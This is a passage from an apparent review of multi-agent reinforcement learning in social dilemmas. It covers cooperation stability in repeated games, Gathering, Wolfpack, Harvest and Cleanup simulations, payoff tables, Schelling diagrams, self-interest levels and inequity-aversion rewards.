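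The stability condition helps explain the older experiments. With Sandholm and Crites's payoffs, (T − R)/(R − P) equals 1, so Pavlov is not stable at any discount factor below 1. The same is true of the payoffs in Axelrod's tournaments, which are ten times as large. That left grim trigger as the only cooperative equilibrium for learners with a one-round memory, and it is fragile because a single exploratory defection ends cooperation. Setting γ at 0.95 to encourage cooperation could not make Pavlov stable.

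*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (September 2026) extends the analysis beyond pairs. Under its general criterion, a set of policies is stable if every action they prescribe is strictly the best one in the long run, given everyone else's policy. The conditions below follow from this criterion. Here c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the partner, so the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 correspond to b = 3 and c = 1, with one point added to each payoff.

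| Setting | Cooperative policy | Stable if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two players meet repeatedly | Pavlov | γ > c/(b − c) | b = 3, c = 1: γ > 0.5 |
| Players see a stranger's reputation with probability q | Cooperate with those in good standing | γq > c/b | b = 3, c = 1, q = 0.9: γ > 0.37 |
| Any defection lowers the benefit of cooperating from b₁ to b₂ until both cooperate again | Always cooperate | γ > c/(b₁ − b₂) | b₁ = 5, b₂ = 2, c = 1: γ > 0.33 |
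| Groups of k pay into a fund whose multiplier falls from r₁ to r₂ when members defect | Always cooperate | k < r₁ + γ(r₁ − r₂) | r₁ = 2.8, r₂ = 1.2, γ = 0.999: at most 4 players |

A higher discount factor makes each condition easier to meet. In the last setting, each member of a larger group has less influence over what happens next.

But these conditions only ensure that learners who already cooperate will keep cooperating. Always defecting is also stable in the repeated game between two players, and the simulated learners that started there escaped through sampling noise. They updated their estimates from batches of experience, and a small batch is more likely than a large one to contain a misleading share of good results from cooperating. The noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, while the rate of escape from defection in a Stag Hunt falls exponentially with batch size.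 The simulations used a discount factor of 0.999, far above what the conditions require, so they didn't test how learners fare near the thresholds.

Noise seems to help here and to hurt in Macy and Flache's model, but it enters the two models at different points. Sampling noise distorts a player's estimates and can make cooperation look worth trying. A mistaken move hurts the partner, who learns from it. Exploration has both effects, which is why the proofs require it to be rare.

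Learners can also avoid defection by interacting in a population instead of in fixed pairs. According to *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, the dynamics that lead two short-sighted gradient learners to a poor result can reverse when each learner has only brief encounters with many others. If players also have some freedom to choose partners, the whole population can reach the best payoffs.

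### Pricing algorithms

Economists study the same learners because they worry that the learners might cooperate. Two sellers who both keep their prices high are cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each could win customers by undercutting the other. Their cooperation costs buyers money, and antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to it. But if each seller leaves pricing to a program that learns on its own, high prices might arise without any agreement.

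Bertrand and colleagues review evidence that pricing algorithms may collude. By 2015, a third of the largest third-party sellers on Amazon set prices by algorithm. In simulated markets studied by Calvano and colleagues and by Klein, Q-learners kept prices high by punishing price cuts. Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt machine-learning pricing tools after 2017, and Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted them. Collusion between algorithms would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

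Whether high prices depend on punishment matters to regulators. Learners without memory can keep prices high only because they haven't discovered how profitable undercutting is, so a seller whose software explored more would soon undercut the rest. But if sellers have learned a punishing policy like Pavlov, each would lose by cutting its price.

### From small games to deep networks

A proof establishes what a given learning rule does in a given game. Bertrand and colleagues' proof, for example, refutes by counterexample the claim that self-interested Q-learners always end in defection. The stability conditions also predict the direction of certain effects, such as a higher discount factor favouring cooperation, and researchers can check these predictions in deep agents. Barfuss (2024) argues in *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence* for combining such analysis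 with simulation, because large simulations are expensive, highly random and difficult to interpret on their own.

The proofs do not carry over to neural networks. The three-step path to Pavlov relies on the fact that changing a table's estimate for one situation does not change the others. In a network, the same weights produce every estimate, so learning about mutual defection can also change what the agent does after mutual cooperation. Programmers can initialize a table with optimistic values, but a network's initial estimates come from random weights.

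Bertrand and colleagues tried a small deep Q-network. They first had it play a random opponent for 500 iterations to approximate the starting values they wanted, then trained it against itself while exploration fell from 1/2 to 0.01. It reached the Pavlov strategy after about 6,000 iterations. This is encouraging, but the game had only two actions and four possible memories, and the network trained only against itself. Sandholm and Crites earlier found less cooperation with networks than with tables in the same game, and suspected that their networks needed more exploration.

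In environments more complex than matrix games, an agent may fail to cooperate because it discounts future rewards too heavily or because it never learned how to share a resource. The equations for matrix games cover only the first cause.

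## Sequential social dilemmas: simulations and the payoff tables drawn from them

In a matrix game, an agent cooperates by choosing a single action, but a herdsman who wants to spare a pasture has to keep his animals off the worn parts for a whole season, often without seeing what the other herdsmen are doing. Leibo and colleagues proposed the sequential social dilemma to model these features. In their model, cooperating and defecting take time and come in degrees, each player sees only part of what the other does, and agents have to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to.

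### When a Markov game is a social dilemma

The definition combines a Markov game with two non-overlapping sets of policies, cooperative and defecting. To sort the policies, a researcher chooses a measure of behaviour, such as how often a policy attacks, and sets two thresholds on it. Policies that attack less often than the lower threshold count as cooperative, those that attack more often than the upper threshold count as defecting, and those in between belong to neither set.

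The next step is to take one policy from each set and have two players play every combination of the two, always from the same starting state. This gives four expected returns. R is each player's return when both follow the cooperative policy, and P is the return when both follow the defecting one. When they follow different policies, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one starting state, these returns meet the four conditions for a social dilemma in a matrix game.

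The definition includes the two sets of policies, so the same Markov game could be a dilemma with one pair of sets and not with another.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues built two games on small grids, each with two learning agents. Each agent had its own deep Q-network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The network received an image of the squares up to 15 ahead of the agent and 10 to either side. The agent used it to choose among eight actions: stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, firing a beam, and standing still. Each episode lasted 1,000 time steps.

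In Gathering, two agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each, and a collected apple grows back after a fixed delay. Agents can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a set number of steps. Firing earns no reward, so the only reason to remove a rival is to collect apples without competition until it returns. The measure of defection is how often an agent fires while both are in play.

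After 40 million steps of training, agents attacked often where apples were scarce or where a tagged rival was removed for a long time. They attacked less where apples were plentiful and tagged rivals returned quickly. These differences appeared early and mostly lasted. When an agent's firing rate did change with further training, it almost always rose.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture rewards every wolf within a certain radius. A wolf that captures alone gets a smaller reward than each wolf gets when both are near. The measure of defection is how often wolves hunt alone. Wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the radius was wider. They learned two ways to cooperate. Some met first and then hunted as a pair, while others found the prey and waited for their partner before touching it.

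Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents while keeping the games the same:

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | rises | rises | Tagging a rival pays off only later (offered for Gathering alone) |
| Larger store of past experience | falls | falls | Agents get more practice at dodging the beam, or at hunting together |
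| Larger network | rises | falls | The harder skill is aiming in Gathering and joint hunting in Wolfpack |

The effect of network size is the most informative of the three. In Gathering, defection is harder to learn because it means hitting a moving target, while a cooperator can pick apples and ignore its rival. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder because it requires coordinating with a partner, whom a lone hunter can ignore. In each game the larger network was better at learning the harder behaviour. This suggests that making agents more capable will not have the same effect on cooperation in every dilemma.

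### Why patient agents defected more

In Gathering, a higher discount factor favours defection because the gain from attacking a rival comes late. An agent that fires its beam earns nothing for doing so and may miss an apple while it aims. Suppose that tagging a rival loses the agent one apple now and brings it two extra apples 50 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two later apples are worth 1.21 apples now, so the attack is worthwhile. With 0.97 they are worth only 0.44, and it is not. In the mathematics of repeated games, patience favours cooperation, but that argument assumes that the gain from defecting comes first and that later retaliation outweighs it. When apples were very abundant, even agents with high discount factors did not learn to attack, because a single agent could not pick the apples as fast as they grew back.

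Retaliation is also difficult for these agents. Each network receives only the current image and keeps no memory of earlier ones, so an agent can't treat a rival differently because of an attack 100 steps ago. The policies that sustain cooperation in repeated matrix games depend on remembering at least the previous round.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, call a social dilemma intertemporal if defecting gives the highest return over any sufficiently short horizon. Their examples are Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone cleans the water supply, and Harvest, where apples grow back only near other apples. In these games, patience should favour cooperation, as the theory predicts. Gathering is probably not intertemporal in this sense, because an agent that looks only a few steps ahead usually does best to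 collect apples and not use the beam.

This reasoning does not explain the Wolfpack results. A wolf that waits for its partner gives up a capture now for a larger reward later, so patient wolves should hunt together more often. But they hunted alone more often, and Leibo and colleagues do not say why.

### From trained agents to a payoff table

An empirical payoff matrix is a payoff table estimated by playing trained policies against one another. It reduces a game of 1,000 steps to a single choice between two policies, so that researchers can compare it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. Leibo and colleagues estimated theirs for Gathering as follows:

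1. They trained agents under many combinations of apple growth and removal time.
2. They took the agents from settings with plentiful apples and short removal as cooperators, and those from settings with scarce apples and long removal as defectors.
3. They chose the setting for which they wanted a table.
4. They drew a cooperator and a defector for each player and played one episode for each of the four pairings.
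5. They entered the rewards in the table and repeated the draw until the averages settled.

The apple counts below are invented results for three draws in one setting. When both players follow the same kind of policy, each entry is the average of their two counts.

| Policy and co-player | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with a cooperator (R) | 41 | 37 | 42 | 40 |
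| Cooperator with a defector (S) | 9 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Defector with a cooperator (T) | 55 | 49 | 52 | 52 |
| Defector with a defector (P) | 25 | 18 | 23 | 22 |

Each agent collects 40 apples when both cooperate and 22 when both defect, while an agent that cooperates with a defector collects 12. Two steady cooperators collect 80 apples together, more than the 64 that a defector and a cooperator collect. An agent that attacks instead of cooperating gains 12 apples against a cooperator (greed) and 10 against a defector (fear), so the setting is a Prisoner's Dilemma for these policies.

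Now suppose tagged agents return much sooner and the averages become R = 40, S = 28, T = 37 and P = 30. Attacking a cooperator now yields 3 fewer apples than cooperating, but a player whose rival attacks still gets 2 more by attacking too. Fear is the only remaining reason to attack, so the table is a Stag Hunt.

In the experiments, most of the Gathering settings that met the conditions were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two defectors did better than a lone cooperator facing a defector because they took turns tagging each other, which gave each some time alone with the apples. Wolfpack produced all three classic games, depending on the radius and the size of the bonus. Some settings were not dilemmas.

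Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The payoff tables alone would suggest similar behavior in the two games, since both contain Prisoner's Dilemmas. A payoff table records how much each policy earns once an agent has learned it, but not how hard the policy is to learn.

### Schelling diagrams for larger groups

A payoff table becomes unwieldy as a group grows. Five players who each choose between two policies can produce 32 combinations. Hughes and colleagues replaced the table with a Schelling diagram, which needs only ten points for five players, two for each possible number of other cooperators.

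Their definition of a dilemma for N players follows the one for two. Everyone must do better when all cooperate than when all defect, and better than a cooperator whom all the others exploit. There must also be fear, greed or both. (The printed conditions for fear and greed compare cooperators and defectors at the same total number of cooperators, which would include the average payoff of cooperators in a group that has none. The diagram makes the sensible comparison, between the two payoffs open to one player when the others' choices are fixed.)

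Hughes et al. (2018) drew Schelling diagrams for five-player versions of Cleanup and Harvest. Instead of sorting agents after training, they altered the games to produce the behaviour they wanted. In Harvest, they created cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small share of the group's reward to encourage cleaning. Both games turned out to be social dilemmas. This method is quick and makes clear which agents are defectors, but a defector that cannot clean is an extreme case, because a selfish agent that could clean might do so when it had no apples left to eat.

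Researchers now use the diagrams to check whether new games are dilemmas. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) built nine such games to run on graphics processors. On their hardware, a billion steps of the simplest game took under three hours, compared with roughly 150 or 1,300 hours for an older version, depending on which of two standard training libraries they used. For the diagrams, the cooperators were agents trained on the whole group's reward, and the defectors were agents trained on their own. The payoffs were averaged over 30 episodes.

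They also matched each game with a classic dilemma on the basis of its rules. The two classifications often disagree:

| Game | What the players do | Classic match | Motive to defect in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Collect coins for 1 point each; taking one of the other player's colour costs that player 2 | Prisoner's Dilemma | fear |
| Mushrooms | Eat mushrooms that feed only the eater, or others that feed the group | Chicken | fear |
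| Coop Mining | Mine iron alone for 1 point, or gold with others for 8 points each | Stag Hunt | greed |
| Gift Refinement | Give away tokens, which triple in number | Stag Hunt | fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Collect "cooperate" or "defect" tokens, then play a matrix game with them | Prisoner's Dilemma | mainly greed |

Gift Refinement is the only game that gives players exactly the motive its classic counterpart implies. In Coins, a player who takes every coin should score more than one who leaves half of them, whatever the partner does. But in the diagram, an agent with a cooperative partner did better by cooperating, possibly because the defectors had trained only with other selfish agents and were not good at exploiting a cooperator.

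### How much self-interest a game tolerates

A Schelling diagram shows whether a game is a dilemma but not how severe the dilemma is. To measure severity, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, suppose that each player agrees in advance to keep a fraction s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. Their measure, the self-interest level, is the largest s at which every player still does better by cooperating, whatever the others do.

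In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, each player keeps a share s of its own points and passes the rest to its partner. Against a cooperator, a player ends with 3 if it cooperates and 4s if it defects, because its partner then has nothing to share. Against a defector, it ends with 4(1 − s) if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Cooperating is better in both cases if s is below 3/4, so the self-interest level is 0.75. In the four-player coin game, each coin given costs its giver half a coin and brings each of the others half a coin. Giving is better only if s is below 1/2, so this is the harder dilemma.

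The self-interest level cannot fall below 1/n for n players. At 1/n, every player receives an equal share of the total, so whatever is best for the group is best for each player. According to Willis and colleagues, sharing also has an advantage over repeated play because repetition leaves a game's bad equilibria in place. Below the self-interest level, defecting is no longer a good response to anything the other players do.

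A Markov game has too many policies to list, so the self-interest level has to be estimated through training. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) started with one agent in each game and added others until the group was full, with every agent maximising its own reward. They then lowered s in steps and continued training to find when the selfish agents changed their behaviour. They ran this five times per game, with 18 million steps at each stage. Their estimate is the largest s at which the group's total reward was not significantly worse than the best they measured.

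In Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents kept their apples growing, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches bare. With seven agents, the total reward rose from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29. At s = 0.29, an apple picked by one co-player is worth 40% as much to an agent as an apple it picks itself. In Clean Up, a version of Cleanup, the required value of s was between 0.25 and 0.29, so the required weight on a co-player's apple was between 40% and 50%.

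These figures are rough. At s = 0.29, Clean Up had a p-value of 0.06, which Willis and colleagues counted as significantly worse because their cutoff was 0.1. With the usual cutoff of 0.05, the estimate would have been one step higher. The best reward they measured is also not the best possible. In Commons Harvest, a single trained agent collected more apples than all seven together, even when the seven shared everything equally, so the group would have earned more if only one of them had harvested.

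Guo and colleagues tried the same kind of sharing in their games, without formally estimating a self-interest level. In Coop Mining, a weight of 25% on each co-player's reward was enough for nearly the best result, whereas Gift Refinement needed full sharing. In Clean Up, a weight of 50% gave a return of 1,780, compared with 970 under full sharing. When every agent receives the same reward, each has difficulty learning which of its own actions helped, and an idle agent earns as much as the rest. In their open version of Commons Harvest, agents needed full sharing to get within 5% of the best result, while Willis and colleagues found that a weight of about 40% was enough. The two teams used different layouts and training procedures, so self-interest levels are probably comparable only within one set-up.

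### Exploration with one shared network

In large simulations, researchers often have all the agents share a single network so that it learns from every agent's experience. Guo and colleagues did this for their main training runs. Willis and colleagues avoided it so that different agents could learn different policies.

In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) tested how sharing a policy affects cooperation. They placed 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid, where each repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. The payoffs were R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + D and S = −D, so a larger D increased both the temptation to defect and the loss from being exploited. A single deep Q-network chose every agent's action, based only on what that agent and its four neighbours had done in the previous round.

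The agents explored by choosing actions at random, favoring those they estimated to be better. A "temperature" setting made their choices more random when it was high, and it fell over 95,000 training steps. Weng and Lee then stopped the learning and measured cooperation over 5,000 more steps, averaging 30 runs for each setting.

With little exploration, the agents mostly cooperated. Cooperation declined steadily as training became more exploratory, and it declined further when D was larger. The same pattern appeared on larger grids and with different network sizes, discount factors and optimisers. Training remained stable and the network settled, but the difference between its estimates for cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero.

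Weng and Lee attribute the collapse to the shared network, which has to fit the experience of many agents at different stages of learning. Their best evidence is that giving the network two extra inputs kept cooperation stable as exploration rose. These inputs were the current temperature and how far training had progressed. This suggests that the collapse occurred partly because the network could not distinguish early, noisy experience from later experience.

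Their other test of this explanation is weaker. They divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each sharing one network, and found that more exploration no longer always reduced cooperation. But these agents cooperated so little to begin with that Weng and Lee lowered their criterion for sustained cooperation from 55% of moves to 15%. On those figures, agents cooperated more when they all shared one network than when each group had its own, at least when exploration was low. The experiment supports the claim that exploration damages cooperation between agents with a shared network, but it does not show that they would cooperate more without one.

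Their check that the collapse was not just leftover randomness during measurement also has a problem. They report cooperation "under greedy evaluation", in which agents should always take the action with the higher estimate, but they set the temperature to 1. By their own formula, this makes choices more random than the 0.1 they used elsewhere.

### Policies missing from the table

The main limitation of payoff tables and Schelling diagrams is that they reflect only the policies researchers trained and how the researchers classified them. With other policies, the same game can look like a different dilemma or no dilemma.

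Mushrooms was not a dilemma for some of the policies that Willis and colleagues tested, although its rewards resemble those of a standard public goods dilemma. In their version, red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, and green ones give everyone a small reward. Each mushroom eaten also makes more of its kind grow, so an agent that eats green ones later gains from those that its co-players eat. Agents that had first trained in smaller groups learned to use this effect, and they earned more by eating green mushrooms even when they maximized only their own reward. The total reward was highest with one defector in the group, and sharing rewards did not improve it. Agents that trained in a full group from the start ate almost nothing but red mushrooms because they had failed to learn the policy that would have earned them more.

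Guo and colleagues did find a dilemma in their SocialJax version of Mushrooms, where sharing rewards raised the return from 232 to 415. The results may differ because the two versions have different rules. For example, eating an orange mushroom takes 0.2 points from every agent in SocialJax but destroys red mushrooms in the version that Willis and colleagues tested. Guo and colleagues' selfish agents may also have got stuck on red mushrooms in the same way.

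The two teams' diagrams for Commons Harvest differ as well. Willis and colleagues' diagram shows a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent always does better by defecting, however many others cooperate. Guo and colleagues' diagram shows a Stag Hunt, in which an agent does better by cooperating if everyone else does. This difference strongly affects whether selfish agents could be expected to keep cooperating once they had learned to.

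A table with two policies can also miss an equilibrium. In the invented Gathering table above, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Suppose a researcher adds a third policy, which collects apples peacefully until its rival fires and then fires back. Two agents using this policy collect 40 apples each, as two cooperators do. If a defector facing one of them collects only 26, because it spends much of the episode out of the game, then neither agent gains by switching to defection, and both using the third policy is an equilibrium too.

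Researchers can reduce this problem by training new policies as best replies to those already in the table and adding them, as policy-space response oracles do. But this adds only policies that a learning algorithm finds. An agent without memory, like those in Gathering, could not have learned the retaliating policy in this example.

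## Simulations of shared resources and public goods

Researchers use payoff tables and Schelling diagrams to compare policies that agents have already learned. To see how a group comes to exhaust or preserve a resource, they follow the agents through training. Most use one of two games. In Harvest, also called Commons Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so agents have to leave some unpicked so that more will grow. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave them to clean a river, which earns no direct reward.

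### The rules of the two games

Harvest is based on a game from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). The game was built to study resources such as fisheries, pastures and groundwater, which are hard to keep people from using and where whatever one user takes is unavailable to others.

Agents move around a grid and earn 1 for each apple they pick. An empty spot may grow a new apple at each later step, with a probability that depends on how many apples are within two squares of it. If there are none, the probability is zero, so a patch that agents have stripped completely stays bare until the episode ends, usually after 1,000 steps. Agents can also fire a beam at one another. Later versions kept this design but changed the numbers:

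| Version | Agents | Regrowth chance per step with 1 apple nearby | With 2 | With 3 | With 5 or more | Effect of the beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | 12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | target leaves the game for 25 steps |
| Hughes and colleagues | 5 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | target loses 50 points, user loses 1 |
| Guo and colleagues | 7 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.025 | target returns to a starting point |

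In the 2017 version, a new apple takes 10 steps on average to grow in an empty spot with five apples around it, and 100 steps in a spot with one apple nearby. In the version by Guo and colleagues, these times are 40 and 1,000 steps, so a nearly empty patch is almost lost. The largest version has sixteen agents and is part of Melting Pot, a suite of test games that Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021).

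In the five-player version of Cleanup by Hughes and colleagues, an orchard lies some distance from a body of water that fills with waste. A new piece of waste appears with probability 0.5 at each step until waste covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up and stop growing at 40%. Each episode starts at that limit, so nobody earns anything until someone cleans. (The printed growth formula is 0.125x, where x is the water's "saturation". Taken literally, apples would grow fastest in the dirtiest water, so x presumably measures how far the waste is below the limit.) Agents must leave the orchard to remove waste with a cleaning beam. They must remove an average of one piece every two steps to keep the waste from rising. Most later versions have seven players.

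### Four measures of a group's outcome

An agent's own return says little about how the group is doing, because every agent can get better at picking apples while the group as a whole collects fewer. Perolat and colleagues therefore introduced four measures for the group. For N agents in an episode of T steps, where Rᵢ is the return of agent i, they are:

- **Efficiency** is the total reward per step: U = (R₁ + … + R_N) / T.
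- **Equality** is one minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality: E = 1 − D / (2N(R₁ + … + R_N)), where D is the sum of the absolute differences |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all i and j. It equals 1 when all agents earn the same and 1/N when one agent earns everything.
- **Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect rewards: S = (t₁ + … + t_N) / N, where tᵢ is the average step at which agent i earns something.
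- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play: P = (NT − X) / T, where X is the number of steps that agents spend out of the game after being hit, added up over all agents.

Suppose two agents play for 1,000 steps. One picks 60 apples at a steady rate throughout. The other picks 20 at a steady rate in the first 200 steps and later spends 100 steps out of the game. Efficiency is then 0.08, equality 0.75, sustainability about 300 and peace 1.9.

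### Depletion and recovery

Perolat and colleagues first trained a single agent on a small map. It learned to harvest almost optimally, leaving enough apples for the rest to regrow. They then trained groups of independent deep Q-learners, twelve in the territory experiments, with the same network size and discount factor as the agents in Gathering. On a large open map, a group went through three phases, which the researchers call naivety, tragedy and maturity.

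For about the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered and picked the apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was close to its peak. The agents gained nothing from the beam and soon stopped using it, so peace rose.

By then, the agents had learned to head straight for the densest patches and stripped them faster than the apples could grow back. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when they moved at random. The map was bare about halfway through each episode.

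The recovery began after about 1,500 episodes. With so few apples left, an agent could gain by tagging a rival and taking the apples the rival would have picked. The agents learned to do this first when apples were scarce, and later when they were more plentiful. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability climbed slightly above their original levels. The group did better because tagged agents could not harvest. Keeping four agents out of play at all times, for example, would take 160 hits per episode. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the tagging beam, the agents kept exhausting the apples before the episode ended.

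The agents had escaped depletion but still faced a social dilemma over whether to tag. Late in training, a tagger earned more than a non-tagger however many others tagged, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to tag. The group would have collected the most with seven agents not tagging. Because tagging benefited the tagger, the recovery does not show that the agents had learned to cooperate.

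### Territories, theory and real commons

One agent conserved apples when a group did not because agents in a group share the benefit of leaving apples unpicked. Suppose that leaving an apple in place produces three more later. A lone agent gives up one apple and gains three. If twelve agents share the later apples equally, the one that held back gets only a quarter of an apple, so it does better to pick the first one now. In this example, an agent gains from holding back only when fewer than three agents share the patch.

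Non-cooperative game theory likewise predicts that self-interested users will generally overuse real commons, such as Hardin's pasture. An agent that can keep the others out has a reason to conserve, because it alone bears the losses from its overharvesting.

To test this, Perolat and colleagues ran an experiment in which only one of twelve agents could use the beam. That agent learned to guard a territory. It stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others, kept the apples there growing and collected more than any other agent. The others generally exhausted the apples everywhere else.

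They then gave all twelve agents the beam and changed the walls. On two maps, walls enclosed four regions, each with a single entrance that one agent could guard. The first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up when all the regions were equally rich, but never did when one region had denser apples. With extra entrances or no walls, being the first to learn brought no such advantage. These comparisons show that walls increase inequality. The evidence that owners harvest more sustainably comes mainly from the experiment with one armed agent, in which the researchers created the inequality themselves.

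The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues found that real communities often manage shared resources without ruining them, contrary to what the theory predicts. Perolat and colleagues point to research on territories in lobster fisheries and to a 2008 laboratory study by Janssen and Ostrom, in which people playing a game much like Harvest often divided the shared resource into separate territories.

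The simulated territories resemble these, but they may arise for different reasons. In Ostrom's account, people bargain, try to reach consensus and take disputes to local officials, which the simulated agents cannot do. Perolat and colleagues conclude that trial-and-error learning may sometimes be enough to sustain a commons, and they note that other organisms also solve such problems. Their simulation supports that possibility, but it cannot show how much of the human success comes from trial and error. It also does not contradict the theory, because walls and a beam make it possible to keep others out. The resource is therefore no longer fully common, and economists already expect owners to conserve what they own.

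### Why selfish agents fail in Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues found that ordinary actor-critic learners did badly in both games. In later work, Cleanup has been harder for selfish agents. Leibo and colleagues trained agents in Melting Pot with three algorithms for a billion steps each. In Cleanup, only the prosocial variants, which were trained on the group's reward, did significantly better than agents that moved at random. Guo and colleagues trained seven selfish agents, which earned 0, compared with 970 when all agents received the same reward.

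Cooperation fails in the two games for different reasons. Harvest is a shared-resource dilemma that begins with plenty of apples, which agents deplete as they get better at picking them. Cleanup is a public goods dilemma that begins with no apples. Cleaning gives an agent no immediate reward, and the apples appear later in another place, where any agent in the orchard can take them before the cleaner arrives.

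A lone agent may not discover that cleaning helps. In Guo and colleagues' version, apples grow only if at least three agents clean, so an agent that cleans alone sees no benefit. Their selfish agents cleaned an average of 9 river tiles, compared with about 110 for agents that shared a reward.

In Cleanup, agents cannot solve the dilemma by excluding others, as they can in Harvest. An agent that guards the orchard still has to leave it to clean the river, and an agent it removes from the game cannot clean. A group in Cleanup can tolerate some free riders, though. When Hughes and colleagues gave agents an added reward that made them cooperate, two of the five did most of the cleaning. In an open Harvest map, everyone has to hold back, because a single agent that takes the last apple from each patch can ruin the harvest for the whole group.

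### The map, the beam and the length of training

Newer simulations confirm that selfish agents deplete the apples in Harvest, but they don't confirm that walls help the agents recover. On Guo and colleagues' open map, selfish agents left less than one apple on the map on average and earned 67, while agents given a common reward earned 420. Selfish agents earned 71 on a map with two rooms that each had one entrance, and 69 when each room had two entrances.

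The beam may explain part of the difference from the 2017 results. In Guo and colleagues' version, a rival hit by the beam goes back to a starting point and can return, whereas in the 2017 version it was out of the game for 25 steps. Apples also grow back more slowly in Guo and colleagues' version. Sharing one network among the agents probably doesn't explain the difference, since agents with separate networks had almost identical training curves. The rooms did matter once agents gave some weight to one another's rewards. A 25% weight on each co-player's reward raised the return from 71 to 191 on the map with single-entrance rooms, but only from 67 to 70 on the open map.

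The type of beam could also explain why Hughes and colleagues' selfish agents did not recover in Harvest. Their beam takes points from a rival but leaves it in the game, so the number of agents harvesting stays the same, and the agent that fires it loses a point for each hit. But Hughes and colleagues also used fewer agents and a different learning algorithm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the beam.

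The map also affects whether learning makes depletion worse. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026), four agents shared a 16-by-16 grid with three apple trees and could see all of it. Agents that moved at random ate the last apple in all 50 test episodes, while selfish agents trained with PPO did so in 25. In the 2017 simulation by Perolat and colleagues, by contrast, random movement left apples plentiful. They had designed their large map so that a single agent could not remove all the apples, but on their smallest map even one random agent sometimes did. The 2026 simulation also removed some apples partway through each test episode and capped regrowth well below the original number.

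Results also depend on the length of training. Perolat and colleagues would have reported that selfish agents preserve the commons if they had stopped after 900 episodes, and that selfish agents deplete it if they had stopped after 1,500. Since 1,500 episodes are only about 1.5 million steps, depletion early in training may not last. In Cleanup, though, selfish agents still did no better than chance after a billion steps.

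## Experiments that change what an agent is rewarded for

Selfish agents fail in Harvest and Cleanup because each is rewarded only for the apples it picks itself. Researchers can keep the game and the learning method the same and change only the reward, so that it also depends on what the agent's co-players receive. If the agents then cooperate where selfish agents did not, the new reward is probably the cause.

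### Guilt and envy

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that many people dislike unequal outcomes, whether they are behind others or ahead of them. In their formula, the utility of player i in a group of N is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α / (N − 1)) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β / (N − 1)) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where r is a player's payoff and both sums run over the other players j. The first sum measures how far others are ahead of player i, and the second how far they are behind. Researchers informally call the two penalties envy and guilt. Suppose three players receive 2, 6 and 1, and the first has an envy weight α of 1 and a guilt weight β of 0.5. The second player is 4 ahead, which costs the first 4/2 = 2. The third is 1 behind, which costs 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25. The first player's utility is 2 − 2 − 0.25 = −0.25. If all three received 1, it would be 1, so this player would give up half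 its payoff for an equal outcome.

The formula assumes that all agents are rewarded at the same time. In a Markov game, one agent may pick an apple at step 10 and another at step 12, and comparing their rewards step by step would show inequality both times. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals in which old rewards fade: eᵢ(t) = γλeᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t), where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how fast rewards fade. At every step, an agent receives its own reward minus envy and guilt penalties calculated from these totals. Each apple counts toward the total for many steps, so a small weight can produce a strong preference. If γλ is 0.95 and the guilt weight is 0.05, an agent that is ahead of everyone and picks another apple incurs an extra penalty of 0.05 at that step and a little less at each later step. If it stays ahead, these penalties add up to 1 point, the same as the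 apple's reward.

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five actor-critic learners in Cleanup and Harvest and varied how many of them had one of the penalties. Guilt and envy helped in different games:

| Game | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | large gain, but most of the group must have it | no gain |
| Harvest | small gain when all five agents have it | large gain, even with one envious agent in five |

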